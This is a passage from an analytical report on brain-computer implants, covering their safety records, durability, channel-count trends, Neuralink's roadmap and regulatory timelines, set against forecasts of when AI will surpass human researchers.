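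The best-known memory experiments do not need a code because they reuse activity that the brain produced. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Ramirez and colleagues labelled the neurons that were active while a mouse explored one box. They then reactivated those neurons with light while giving the mouse shocks in a second box. The mouse later froze in the first box, where it had never received a shock. The researchers had joined two of the mouse's experiences without composing a new one. They also needed genetic modification to target the right cells.

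*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson et al., 2018) reports a comparable experiment in people. The participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. The researchers modelled the activity that accompanied correct answers in a picture-memory test, then stimulated the hippocampus with patterns from each patient's model. Performance improved by about 35%. The pictures still reached the patients through their eyes, and the stimulation helped them remember what they had seen.

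Skills pose a further difficulty because, Jiang argues, a pianist's brain activity would be of little use to another person unless it suited that person's hands, muscles, senses and previous experience. Learning to ride a bicycle similarly adjusts the brain to a particular body through repeated errors and corrections. This is a strong argument against acquiring skills instantly, but Jiang acknowledges that it leaves open whether purely factual knowledge could be transferred.

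Jiang suggests that stimulation could also speed up learning by providing richer feedback, correcting errors sooner and guiding plasticity, the brain's ability to change its connections. One method delivers a pulse each time a chosen neuron fires, to try to strengthen the link between two sites. Song, Kerr and colleagues (2013) studied such changes in primates in *Cortical Plasticity Induced by Spike-Triggered Microstimulation in Primate Somatosensory Cortex*, and warn that stimulation could also leave a region dysfunctional or even epileptic.

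If stimulation halved the practice needed for a 1,000-hour skill, it would save 500 hours, which a faster link to a screen could not do. It might not need much bandwidth, because the timing and location of the pulses probably matter more than their number. But people still would not learn at the pace of AI, because each person would have to practise for the other 500 hours, while a developer can copy a trained model to another computer.

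## Safety and durability as channel counts rise

Anyone who used an implant to work with AI would presumably want to keep it for decades, but few people have had one at all, let alone for ten years. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a count of 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. It does not pool their complication rates because the trials defined harm and measured follow-up in different ways.

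### What each trial counted

The largest published safety record for penetrating electrodes comes from the BrainGate trial. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) covers the trial's first 14 participants, who each had one or two arrays of 96 electrodes. The implants stayed in for an average of 872 days, about 33 person-years in total. No device-related problem killed anyone, left anyone permanently more disabled or forced surgeons to remove the device within a year, which was the trial's main safety test. Twelve people completed the year, and the other two died of ALS.

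A device can pass that test despite many problems. Rubin and colleagues counted 68 device-related problems, six of them serious. About half were skin complaints around the incision or the connector on the head. Two men with earlier brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery. One had received no preventive medication and the other had missed two doses, so the protocol now includes a week of preventive medication. Another participant, whose doctors had paused his blood thinners for the operation, developed a clot in the lung. A fourth had prolonged seizures more than 18 months after implantation, and doctors needed anaesthetics and several epilepsy drugs to stop them. They never found the cause, though the seizures began in a different part of the brain from the array.

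In January 2026, when it had 21 participants, Neuralink reported no serious device-related events of any kind, according to Radio USA. BrainGate had six by that measure. The N1 has no connector through the skin, which should help, but its users have had their implants for much less time than BrainGate's. Neuralink had only three participants in February 2025, so at least 18 of the 21 had lived with the implant for less than a year. The count also evidently leaves out failures that cause no injury, since the first participant lost most of his electrodes. Neuralink's British trial is an early feasibility study, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*, and such studies are too small to measure rare harms.

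Doctors have long placed grids similar to surface films on the brains of people with epilepsy to locate their seizures. Known complications include infection, bleeding and leaks of the fluid around the brain. Xing and colleagues caution that this use differs from living with a BCI for years. Long-term evidence on surface BCIs comes mostly from single cases. Reports on people with 1,024-channel films, the size Precision makes, cover only brief use during surgery, and Precision's US clearance limits its film to 30 days in place.

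Clots and blockage of the vein are the specific dangers of endovascular electrodes. The Stentrode sits in a vein that drains much of the brain, and a clot there can cause a stroke. Surgeons implanted it in four people in SWITCH, the first human trial. Scans after 3 and 12 months showed no clot or blockage, and the electrodes had moved by less than half a millimetre on average. According to NeurologyLive, no one had a lasting neurological deficit. The eight device-related problems, mostly bruising, were mild. Participants took two anti-clotting drugs for three months and then aspirin for the rest of the year. Such drugs make bleeding more likely.

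COMMAND, the American trial that followed, had six participants. According to Synchron, none died or suffered lasting disability because of the device within a year, and none had a serious problem in the brain or blood vessels. Their surgeons prepared with unusual care. Bioengineers in Buffalo 3D-printed a patient's blood vessels so that the team could rehearse (Goldbaum, 2024). Results might be worse in a busy hospital that skipped this step.

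### How much risk a clean record leaves open

If each person has a probability p of a serious event, the chance that n people all escape it is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean record is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table applies this formula to each trial.

| Trial | Route | People | Follow-up | What nobody had | True risk could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
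| BrainGate | Penetrating | 12 | 1 year | Device-related death, lasting disability or removal | 22% |
| Neuralink | Penetrating | 21 | Mostly under 1 year | Any serious device-related event | 13% |
| SWITCH | Endovascular | 4 | 1 year | A clot or blockage in the target vein | 53% |
| COMMAND | Endovascular | 6 | 1 year | Device-related death or lasting disability | 39% |

These are upper limits, and the true risks are probably much lower. Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons place electrodes far inside the brain to treat movement disorders, is a rough guide. Rubin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,714 people who had it for tremor, in which 3.4% had an infection, 2.4% a haemorrhage and 2.3% a seizure. A few per cent is therefore a reasonable guess for penetrating electrodes too. A trial would need about 150 people without a single event to show that a serious risk is below 2%, and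 about 300 to show that it is below 1%.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. Rubin and colleagues calculate that their data had less than a 1% chance of revealing a doubling in the normal rate of brain infection. Even the rate of serious events is uncertain. The six serious events amount to one for every 5.6 years of use, but if such events occur at random, the true rate could be anywhere from one every 2.6 years to one every 15.

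### Bleeding, infection, scarring and wear

A needle entering the cortex can tear a small blood vessel, and the blood can injure nearby tissue or set off a seizure. Two BrainGate participants had early seizures, and surgeons had noticed about 2 ml of blood around an array while operating on one of them.

Bacteria can enter wherever a wire crosses the skin. BrainGate had only one skin infection and none in the brain, which Rubin and colleagues attribute to strict washing and wound care. Infections also occur with devices that have no wire through the skin. In a long-term trial of a fully implanted stimulator for epilepsy, 12.1% of 230 people had an infection at the implant site.

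Scarring develops more slowly. The brain shifts slightly with every heartbeat and turn of the head, and a stiff array does not move exactly with it. *Finite element model predicts micromotion-induced strain profiles* used a computer model to estimate how much this strains the tissue around a Utah array, the type used in BrainGate. Electrodes at the edges and corners caused more strain than those in the interior, and in people's motor cortex, electrodes with higher predicted strain tended to record weaker signals. Strain can thicken the scar around an electrode. Because spikes fade quickly with distance, even a thin layer of scar between an electrode and the nearest neurons can weaken the signal.

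Electrodes also wear out. Xing and colleagues describe a study of 980 electrodes from ten arrays that surgeons removed from three people after 2.6 to 5.8 years. Researchers found damage to the coatings, insulation, shafts and tips. For one type of electrode, the results of a standard electrical test correlated with several kinds of damage, but the relationship varied between materials and arrays, so doctors can't rely on that test alone to tell whether an implant is deteriorating.

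The safety evidence for endovascular devices has similar gaps. In sheep, tissue grew over the Stentrode and the vein changed shape unevenly, while the electrical readings stayed stable. Xing and colleagues conclude that following four people for a year cannot establish how the vein wall will respond later, or whether doctors could safely remove an old stent.

### The threads that came out

Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. Some of the threads then slid out of his cortex, and his cursor control deteriorated. Neuralink disclosed this about 100 days after the operation, in its *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). According to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*, about 85% of the threads had detached, which would mean that about 870 of the 1,024 electrodes were lost. His brain had shifted up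 to three times as much as the company expected.

Neuralink already knew of the problem from animal trials, according to Reuters' *Musk's Neuralink says second trial implant went well, no thread retraction issue* (2024). Engineers responded without further surgery by making the recording software more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons, improving the decoder and changing the user interface. Arbaugh went on to set his record with the electrodes he had left.

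For the second participant, Alex, the surgical team reduced the brain's movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain. A smaller gap presumably leaves less loose thread for a moving brain to pull on. A later *PRIME Study Progress Update* reports that Neuralink had seen no retraction in Alex by August 2024. But Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 39% of Alex's electrodes were working, so an electrode may not provide a signal even if its thread stays in place. The company had also considered inserting threads deeper, which might hold them better but would take them past more blood vessels.

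In May 2026, surgeons in Toronto made a larger change to the operation by inserting the threads through an intact dura, the membrane around the brain. Neuralink announced the operation on 30 June. Surgeons had previously cut the dura open because it is hard to pierce and hides the vessels underneath. Wexler reports in *Neuralink tests brain implant approach that leaves protective layer intact* that engineers made the needles slightly thicker so they would not bend or break, and developed imaging that lets the robot see vessels through the membrane. They practised in hundreds of experiments on artificial dura and model brains. The participant moved a cursor within an hour of the operation.

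Leaving the dura closed removes a delicate step and should reduce fluid leaks. But a thicker needle makes a wider wound in the cortex, and surgeons may find it harder to spot and stop a bleed under a closed membrane. Neuralink would need many more operations to show that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

### How long recordings last

Recordings from Utah arrays have lasted better than many people expected. *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants* (Hahn, Stein and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 arrays in the same people as Rubin and colleagues' safety study. On average, 35.6% of electrodes detected spikes, so Alex's 39% may be fairly normal, although Neuralink may define a working electrode differently. The average fell only from 41% in the first three months to 34% in the last three, which came an average of 2.8 years later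 and, in the longest case, more than seven years later.

Performance varied widely between arrays. Three deteriorated sharply within the first year, one of them after an accidental blow to the connector. Another worked poorly from the start, probably because tension on its wires had kept the tips from entering the cortex properly. Of the 14 arrays that Hahn and colleagues could test for decoding, 11 gave useful information about intended movement throughout. Data collection ended when participants left the trial, so the data don't show how long the surviving arrays would have lasted.

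Decoding quality rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so each doubling added about the same amount. The published version of the study, *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn, 2026), estimates that the weakest arrays would need many orders of magnitude more electrodes to match a hand-held mouse. If the relationship holds for larger implants, spare electrodes would make them more durable, because a device that lost half its electrodes would lose only the decoding quality that its last doubling had added. Hahn's team measured the trend only up to 192 electrodes.

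The longest home use of a surface implant shows how much a person can lose when recordings deteriorate. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* describes a woman in Utrecht who received electrode strips in October 2015 and used them at home for almost seven years. For more than three of those years, the implant was her only way to start a conversation. It became unreliable, although nobody found a technical fault, and she stopped using it 7.5 years after the surgery. She had also needed an operation in 2020 to replace the transmitter in her chest, because the team expected replacements to become unavailable soon.

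Stimulating electrodes can also last for years. Xing and colleagues cite a study of five people who received more than 170 million pulses to the brain's touch area over a combined 27 years. One still felt the artificial touch after ten years. The current needed to produce a sensation rose by about 3.7 microamps a year on average. On 53 occasions a sensation continued after stimulation stopped, once for over nine minutes, but it was never painful.

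Paradromics (2026) reported in October that its electrodes had recorded stable spikes in two sheep for more than four years. Both animals remained healthy and the arrays had not moved. The result shows that these electrodes can last four years in a living brain, but two animals give very little information about how often the electrodes would fail. By the formula above, even a 78% failure rate would leave a 5% chance that the electrodes would last in both sheep. Paradromics also did not report whether other sheep had started the study but not finished it. A separate study of the complete implant has stable recordings from six sheep for nearly two years, which is better evidence for the product but covers less time.

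### How risk grows with channels

Channel count alone is a poor guide to how dangerous an implant is. BISC has 64 times as many electrodes as the N1, but a surgeon lays it on the brain as a single chip. Adding electrodes to a film or needle of the same size hardly changes the injury, provided the electronics stay within their heat limit. But with more electrodes on one device, a single infection or broken seal could disable them all.

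Each additional insertion, however, adds another chance of a harmful bleed. The N1 has 64 threads with 16 electrodes each. The table shows the chance of at least one harmful bleed, assuming each thread independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. This rate is purely illustrative.

| Channels | Contacts per thread | Threads | Chance of a harmful bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 0.6% |
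| 16,000 | 16 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 62,500 | 99.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% |

A million channels on today's threads would therefore make a harmful bleed almost certain. To bring the total risk down to 2%, the robot would have to cut the risk per thread to about 1 in 3 million. Putting more contacts on each thread helps a great deal, but a thread with 1,000 contacts might have to be wider or stiffer.

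Covering more brain regions usually requires more devices. Rubin and colleagues' safety data cover people with one or two arrays, but later BrainGate participants have had up to six. *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* cautions that nobody knows whether the 1,024-channel implants tested in monkeys would suit people. Each extra endovascular stent would occupy another vein, and a clot would be more dangerous if the neighbouring veins that might carry diverted blood also held stents.

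Repeated operations add up in the same way. If each procedure has an independent 2% risk of serious harm, the chance of at least one such event in ten procedures is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

Someone who received an implant at 30 and replaced it every five years until 80 would have ten procedures. If each implant lasted ten years, they would have five, and the risk would fall to about 10%. Stephen Ryu, the chief medical officer of Paradromics, therefore regards durability as a safety issue. The calculation treats the risks as independent, which is only approximately right. Ten arrays placed in one operation would share one anaesthetic and perhaps one opening, so the total risk could be lower. Later operations at the same site could be riskier than the first because of scar tissue.

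### Why healthy users need a lower risk

For someone who can barely communicate, an implant like Casey Harrell's may well be worth a few per cent risk of serious harm. A healthy person, who can already talk and use a mouse, would gain much less. The harm would also affect far more people. If a million healthy people each took a 2% risk, about 20,000 would suffer serious harm.

The present trials could also miss harms that matter to healthy users. BrainGate participants accepted that arrays in the motor cortex might worsen their paralysis. Rubin and colleagues saw no sign of this but acknowledge that a small loss of movement could go unnoticed in people who were already so weak. In a healthy user, the same electrodes would enter cortex that controls a working hand, and for a surgeon or violinist, even a slight loss of dexterity could outweigh the implant's benefits.

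Healthy users would probably want upgrades, which makes removal more important. Surgeons removed arrays from five BrainGate participants when their time in the trial ended, and three of the removals were uneventful. In one of the other two, a piece of tissue about 5 mm across, including some cortex, came out with the array. In the other, the dura had stuck so firmly to the brain that the surgeon stopped trying to retrieve all of the wire. Neither person had lasting symptoms. Woeppel, Hughes and colleagues examined six arrays from two other people in *Explant Analysis of Utah Electrode Arrays Implanted in Human Cortex for Brain-Computer-Interfaces* (2021), and Rubin and colleagues call the findings comparable. Upgrading every few years would repeat these risks, while leaving old electrodes in place would gradually fill the best sites.

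Enhancement could still become routine surgery. Healthy people already have medically unnecessary operations on their eyes and faces, and many procedures become safer as surgeons gain experience. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once it has shown that the device is safe. Robots could make the insertions more consistent, and the company says its new approach through the dura is faster and easier to scale, according to Road to VR's *Elon Musk’s Brain-chip Startup Aims for Scalability with New Transdural Procedure*. BrainGate's experience supports some of this optimism. About half of its device-related problems involved the skin around the incision or connector, and a fully implanted device needs no connector. A week of preventive medication might also have avoided the early seizures.

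If the risk of a serious event fell to 0.1% per procedure, ten procedures would carry a total risk of about 1%, which some healthy people would probably accept for a large benefit. Demonstrating a risk that low would require about 3,000 people to undergo the procedure without a serious event. Medical use could eventually provide that many patients, but slow failures would still take years to appear. A coating that wears through after 15 years would look sound in a five-year trial of any size.

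## Channel-count trends, company roadmaps and timescales

Almost all the human safety evidence comes from implants with about 1,000 channels or fewer. Reaching a million channels from there would take about ten doublings. That would take until about 2100 at the pace of past laboratory recordings, or until about 2033 at the pace Neuralink has announced for its own implants.

### How fast recordings have grown

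In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording counted how many neurons researchers had recorded at once with electrodes. The number had doubled about every 7.4 years for five decades, according to *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024). *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) reports that experiments over the next decade matched the predicted growth.

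More recent estimates of the doubling time are somewhat shorter. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that Stevenson has shortened his own to six years. The paper also used a language model to find newer studies and arrived at 5.2 years for recordings since 1990. Nine of the ten largest electrode recordings in that survey came from Neuropixels, a family of thin silicon research probes. One type has nearly 1,000 recording sites and can pick up more than 500 neurons in a mouse, according to Scientific American. The recent growth therefore depends heavily on one design, and a successor may not arrive on schedule.

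The number of neurons recorded by calcium imaging has grown much faster, doubling every 1.6 years. The method uses a microscope to film neurons carrying a molecule that glows when they are active. Researchers have used it to record nearly every neuron in small transparent animals such as zebrafish larvae. *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (2017) describes the goal of the BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme, of recording a million neurons at once in awake animals, and imaging has since reached that number in mice. But because the method needs glowing neurons and a clear view of them, these counts are little evidence of what an implant could do in a person.

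These counts also mix imaging with electrode recording. Imaging follows each neuron more slowly, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* did not compare signal quality. Channel counts for chips have a similar problem. *Trend Investigation of Biopotential Recording Front-End Channels for Invasive and Non-Invasive Applications* (2023) found no chip with more than 20 channels before 2000 and some with tens of thousands since, but it counts every channel on a chip, whether or not they can all work at once. On BISC, Columbia's surface chip, the total is 64 times the number that can work at once.

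Electrode counts in human implants have grown at about the same pace as those in laboratory devices. BrainGate began in 2004 with 96-electrode Utah arrays, and the first person received Neuralink's N1, which has 1,024 electrodes, in January 2024. That is 3.4 doublings in about 20 years, or one about every six years. The Utah array reached only 128 channels over the same period, so nearly all of the increase came in one jump, from the switch to a new kind of device. Almost three years later, the N1 still has 1,024 electrodes.

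### Neuralink's roadmap and its record

Neuralink plans to go much faster. Huanqiu's *马斯克公布脑机接口重大进展* (2025), a Chinese news report, summarises the roadmap the company presented on 27 June 2025. Neuralink planned to put an implant in the speech cortex by the end of 2025 and to reach 3,000 electrodes in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and more than 25,000 in 2028. It also expected the first Blindsight recipient in 2026, several implants in one person in 2027, and some exploration of deep integration with AI in 2028. Reports differ on the electrode count for 2027, but the overall pace depends on the 2028 figure.

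In *Neuralink implants BCI in 7 patients*, Chang and Chen call this a roadmap for a "whole brain interface by 2028", but that name overstates the implant's coverage. If each of 25,000 electrodes picked up four neurons, the implant would record 100,000 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, or about one in a million.

The table sets the roadmap's early steps, and a forecast that Musk made in 2024, against the position in early December 2026.

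| Promise | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech implant | Late 2025 | Trial began in October 2025 |
| First Blindsight recipient | 2026 | None announced |
| About 3,000 electrodes | 2026 | None announced in a person |
| More than 1,000 people with implants | 2026 | More than 30 |

The speech trial started roughly on time, since FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* lists its start date as 3 October 2025. Blindsight could still meet its date, as zhangguanghua judged on 3 December that the first implantation would most likely happen before the end of the year.

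The status of the 3,000-electrode device is less clear. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026) reports that Musk announced an implant with three times the capability, which could be ready in 2026. Neuralink does not appear to have announced implanting it in anyone. "Three times the capability" need not mean three times the electrodes, though the figure matches the roadmap.

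Musk's largest miss was on the number of people implanted. In mid-2024 he said that more than 1,000 implants were achievable in 2026, according to Basenor's *Neuralink in 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post that calls the figure an optimistic target. Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* reports that Neuralink had implanted 12 people by September 2025. It had 21 participants in January 2026, 26 in June and more than 30 in November. Growth slowed from nine people in the roughly four months to January to five in the next five months, although Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) describes it as an acceleration.

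Neuralink has therefore kept closest to its schedule where it could reuse the N1, and fallen behind where it needed new hardware or many more operations. The sample is small, and most medical device companies miss target dates. Precision Neuroscience, however, said in 2024 that it planned to release its first commercial product the following year, and it received US clearance in 2025, although only for temporary use.

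### Ten doublings

If the number of channels doubles every T years, the time from 1,024 to a million is

T × log2(1,000,000 / 1,024) ≈ 9.9 T

Neuralink's roadmap goes from 1,024 electrodes in mid-2025 to 25,000 in mid-2028. That is 4.6 doublings in three years, so the doubling time T is about 0.65 years, or eight months. The table projects each pace from December 2026 because the N1 still had 1,024 electrodes then.

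| Pace | Doubling time | Years to a million | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, 2011 estimate | 7.4 years | 73 | 2100 |
| Electrodes, Stevenson's update | 6 years | 60 | 2086 |
| Electrodes, since 1990 | 5.2 years | 52 | 2078 |
| Calcium imaging in animals | 1.6 years | 16 | 2042 |
| Neuralink's roadmap | 8 months | 6.5 | 2033 |

The last row depends heavily on the starting point. Neuralink put 1,024 electrodes into a person in January 2024. If it reaches 25,000 at the end of 2028, it will have doubled the count every 13 months on average, and at that rate going from 1,024 to a million channels would take almost 11 years. Even that estimate assumes the company can keep up the pace after 2028, when the heat from the amplifiers and the risk of bleeding from extra threads would become much harder to manage.

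The projections in the historical rows may be too slow because they are based on academic laboratories, which had little money for custom chips and no surgical robot. A company can design directly for 10,000 channels, and the jump from 96 to 1,024 shows that progress can come in large steps. These curves can't narrow the date much beyond a range of 2033 to 2100, and the early end relies on a schedule that Neuralink has so far not kept for hardware.

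There are too few data points to fit a curve for surface electrodes. Precision Neuroscience began its first human study in 2023 with a film of 1,024 electrodes covering one square centimetre. Surgeons at Mount Sinai (2024) have mapped the brain's touch area with 2,048 electrodes, and in April 2024 a team there used four films to reach 4,096. The count doubled twice in less than a year, and at that rate it would reach a million in another three or four years. The record has not risen since, so the average from 2023 to the end of 2026 is one doubling every 1.7 years, and at that rate reaching a million would take about 14 years. If the count doubled every 7.4 years, as in the longer trend, it would take 59 years.

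The count also rose because surgeons temporarily laid more films side by side during an operation. A million electrodes at that density would need nearly 1,000 films, with a total area of about one and a half sheets of A4 paper. For long-term surface implants, the San Francisco participant's 253 electrodes are a more realistic starting point, and reaching a million from there would take 12 doublings.

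Endovascular electrode counts show no trend. Synchron used 16 electrodes in both its first human trial and the next. The vein would run out of useful space long before it held a million electrodes, so it means little that the sixteen doublings required would take about 118 years at the historical pace. Synchron could reach the earlier estimate of about 175 useful contacts on one stent, which is 3.5 doublings away, with a single redesign.

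Three other approaches could change these estimates. Merge Labs is interested in ultrasound, which reaches deep into the brain and can detect the changes in blood flow that follow neural activity. Those changes take seconds, so ultrasound may cover much more of the brain but be slow. Science Corp, Hodak's current company, is working on implants that carry living neurons, which would grow into the brain and form connections there. *Distributed implantable microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation* reviews a third approach, networks of wireless chips the size of a grain of sand. None of the three has a series of human results to extrapolate from, but funding is available. *Neurotech Notables #56* (2026) gives reported valuations of $850 million for Merge Labs and $1.5 billion for Science Corp.

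### Why the curves do not predict bits per second

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) plots an "information rate" for neural recordings over time, defined as the number of neurons multiplied by the samples per second, which are capped at 200. This is a sensible way to compare microscopes with electrodes, but it measures something close to the raw data rate, not the bandwidth of an interface. A thousand neurons would score up to 200,000 a second, whether the animal was awake or asleep.

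User information rates have grown more slowly than channel counts. The best participant in the 2017 study by Pandarinath and colleagues averaged 4.2 bits/s with 192 channels, and Neuralink's P15 reached 11.32 bits/s in October 2026 with 1,024. Between the two results, the channel count rose about 5.3-fold and the rate about 2.7-fold, so the rate doubled about once every 6.7 years. At that pace, it would reach 100 bits/s in about 21 years, 1,000 bits/s in about 43 and a megabit per second in about 110.

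Those dates are no more reliable than the ones for channels. They are based on results from two people on two different grids, and a good part of the gain came from better software. More importantly, the projected line continues without slowing past the few tens of bits per second at which people seem to make conscious choices. An exponential curve fits early growth equally well whether or not that growth later levels off.

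Exponential growth in channels would also bring only linear gains in decoding quality if the logarithmic pattern that Hahn and colleagues found holds for larger implants. Each doubling of the channel count would add the same gain, and doublings would come every eight months on Neuralink's roadmap or every seven years on the historical trend.

### Is a whole-brain interface a matter of data?

Precision argues that the million-neuron goal was the wrong target. On 1 October 2026 it published a preprint describing an atlas of the human nervous system that pools recordings from 70 surgical patients at 12 medical centres. Benjamin Rapoport, the company's co-founder and chief science officer, called a whole-brain interface "more fundamentally, a data milestone" than a hardware one, as quoted in Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026).

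The atlas combines over 180 hours of recordings from 87,342 electrodes, covering more than 100,000 locations. Precision describes the coverage as functionally but not anatomically complete. The maps of different patients agreed in useful ways. For example, the finger areas followed the same order from one person to the next, with neighbouring areas 0.8 to 2 mm apart. The team also decoded arm movement in real time, and decoded speech and facial expressions from another area.

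Kording made a similar prediction in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011), published the same year as his and Stevenson's trend. He expected better tools to shift the bottleneck from obtaining data to interpreting it. The human trials partly support this, because new software has repeatedly improved the performance of implants already in place. A surgeon could also use an atlas to find where a few hundred electrodes would be most useful, and the atlas could give a new user's decoder a better starting point.

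But pooling data from many patients cannot replace recording many places in one brain at once. The atlas averages about 1,250 electrodes and 2.6 hours per patient, so it can show where activity related to finger movements usually appears in the brain, but not what 100,000 places in one person's brain are doing as that person forms a thought. If two regions carry information only in combination, recording each region in a different patient will miss it, however many patients are included.

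Neuralink's experience also suggests caution. It has more than 50,000 hours of recordings, nearly 300 times as many as the atlas, but models trained on several participants together have not yet improved live control. Surface recordings may pool better across patients, since they average over thousands of neurons and depend less on exact electrode placement. Precision could test this fairly easily by training a decoder on 69 patients and measuring how many minutes of data it needs from the seventieth, compared with one trained from scratch.

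The company stands to gain from this argument because it has access to many surgical patients but does not have a permanent implant. It raised $250 million a week before the preprint appeared. Even if the argument is right, an atlas would mostly make existing channel counts more useful. That could bring speech-rate communication closer for people with paralysis, but it would not help anyone decide what to say more quickly.

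### From a pivotal trial to healthy users

Neuralink announced in late November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin LINK, which the company calls the first US pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial is the large study a company uses to support an application for approval. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that people with ALS may be eligible, but that Neuralink did not give the trial's size or length. *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (AiSeek, 2026) adds that follow-up will run to 24 months.

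Neuralink took three and a half years to get this far. The FDA cleared its first human study in May 2023 under an Investigational Device Exemption, which lets a company use an unapproved device to collect safety and effectiveness data (Shapiro, *Trial of brain-computer interface device for ALS now enrolling*). The first operation followed in January 2024. CenterWatch's *Precise Robotically IMplanted Brain-Computer InterfacE* lists 15 participants and an end date of January 2031 for the study, and Syfrah lists safety follow-up of up to six years.

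If the last LINK participant has surgery at the end of 2027, two years of follow-up would end in late 2029, and approval might come in 2030 or 2031, after analysis and FDA review. Approval could come about a year earlier if the FDA accepted results after six or twelve months. A serious safety problem or slow recruitment would delay it.

Approval would also cover only the device tested in the trial, apparently the N1. An implant with 10,000 or 25,000 electrodes would need new safety evidence, especially if it had more threads or reached deeper into the brain. By 2030, Neuralink could have a device with many more electrodes in early trials while doctors could prescribe only the one with 1,024.

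Other companies are on similar schedules. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) describes the leading developers as moving from feasibility studies to pivotal trials. Paradromics received permission for its first long-term trial in November 2025 and will follow its first participant for six years. China has moved faster, and in March 2026 its regulator approved a Neuracle implant for clinical use, according to *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (Chu, 2026).

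Neuralink plans to show that its implant is safe in patients before moving to healthy users, according to Contrary Research. Showing that the risk of serious harm is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 people with implants, which would take well over a century at the company's recent pace of about 15 to 20 implants a year.

Neuralink expects to speed up to 20,000 operations a year by 2031, at about five clinics, according to investor documents seen by Bloomberg and reported in Health Tech World's *Neuralink targets 20,000 brain chip patients by 2031* (2025). Each clinic would have to perform about 11 operations a day, every day of the year, and the annual total would have to double roughly every six months until 2031. If Neuralink met this target, it would have its 3,000 patients by about 2031 and would complete five years of follow-up in about 2036. Some healthy people could get implants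 earlier, because US doctors are allowed to use an approved device for purposes that the FDA has not reviewed, or because another country may be more permissive. But widespread use by healthy people before the mid-2030s looks unlikely.

### The AI calendar

Forecasts for AI have much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts, which the AI Futures Project published in November, assume that nobody deliberately slows development very much.

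Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration. The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues wrote their update quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

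Slower forecasts still fall well before most of the implant dates. One method in the same update, which extrapolates from how much AI companies say AI speeds up their staff, gives mid-2028. As recently as August, the most bullish forecaster gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding, an easier milestone, was mid-2028, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group has changed its dates by a year or more within months and could be wrong again in either direction.

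The table puts the two calendars together. The implant dates assume that things go fairly well.

| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, November 2026 forecast | 2027 |
| Same milestone, most bullish August 2026 forecast | Even odds before 2029 |
| 25,000 electrodes, Neuralink's roadmap | 2028 |
| A megabit per second, Musk's guess | 2029 |
| US approval of the N1 for people with paralysis | 2029–2031 |
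| A million channels at the roadmap's pace | 2033 |
| Widespread use by healthy people | Mid-2030s at the earliest |
| A million channels at the historical pace | 2078–2100 |

A deliberate slowdown in AI development could bring the two timescales closer together. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model over safety concerns and that OpenAI has called for a slower pace without making specific commitments. A delay of months would make little difference, because the slowdown would have to last most of a decade for implants to reach healthy people before AI outperforms the best human researchers.

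AI could also speed up the development of implants. It could design better decoders and test them on existing recordings without another operation. It could also help engineers find amplifiers that use less power, or materials that last longer in the brain. Clinical trials would be harder to shorten, because designing a device faster doesn't shorten a two-year follow-up. Regulators might accept less follow-up if a computer model could predict how an implant would fail, but engineers would first have to check the model's predictions against implants that had already spent years in people.
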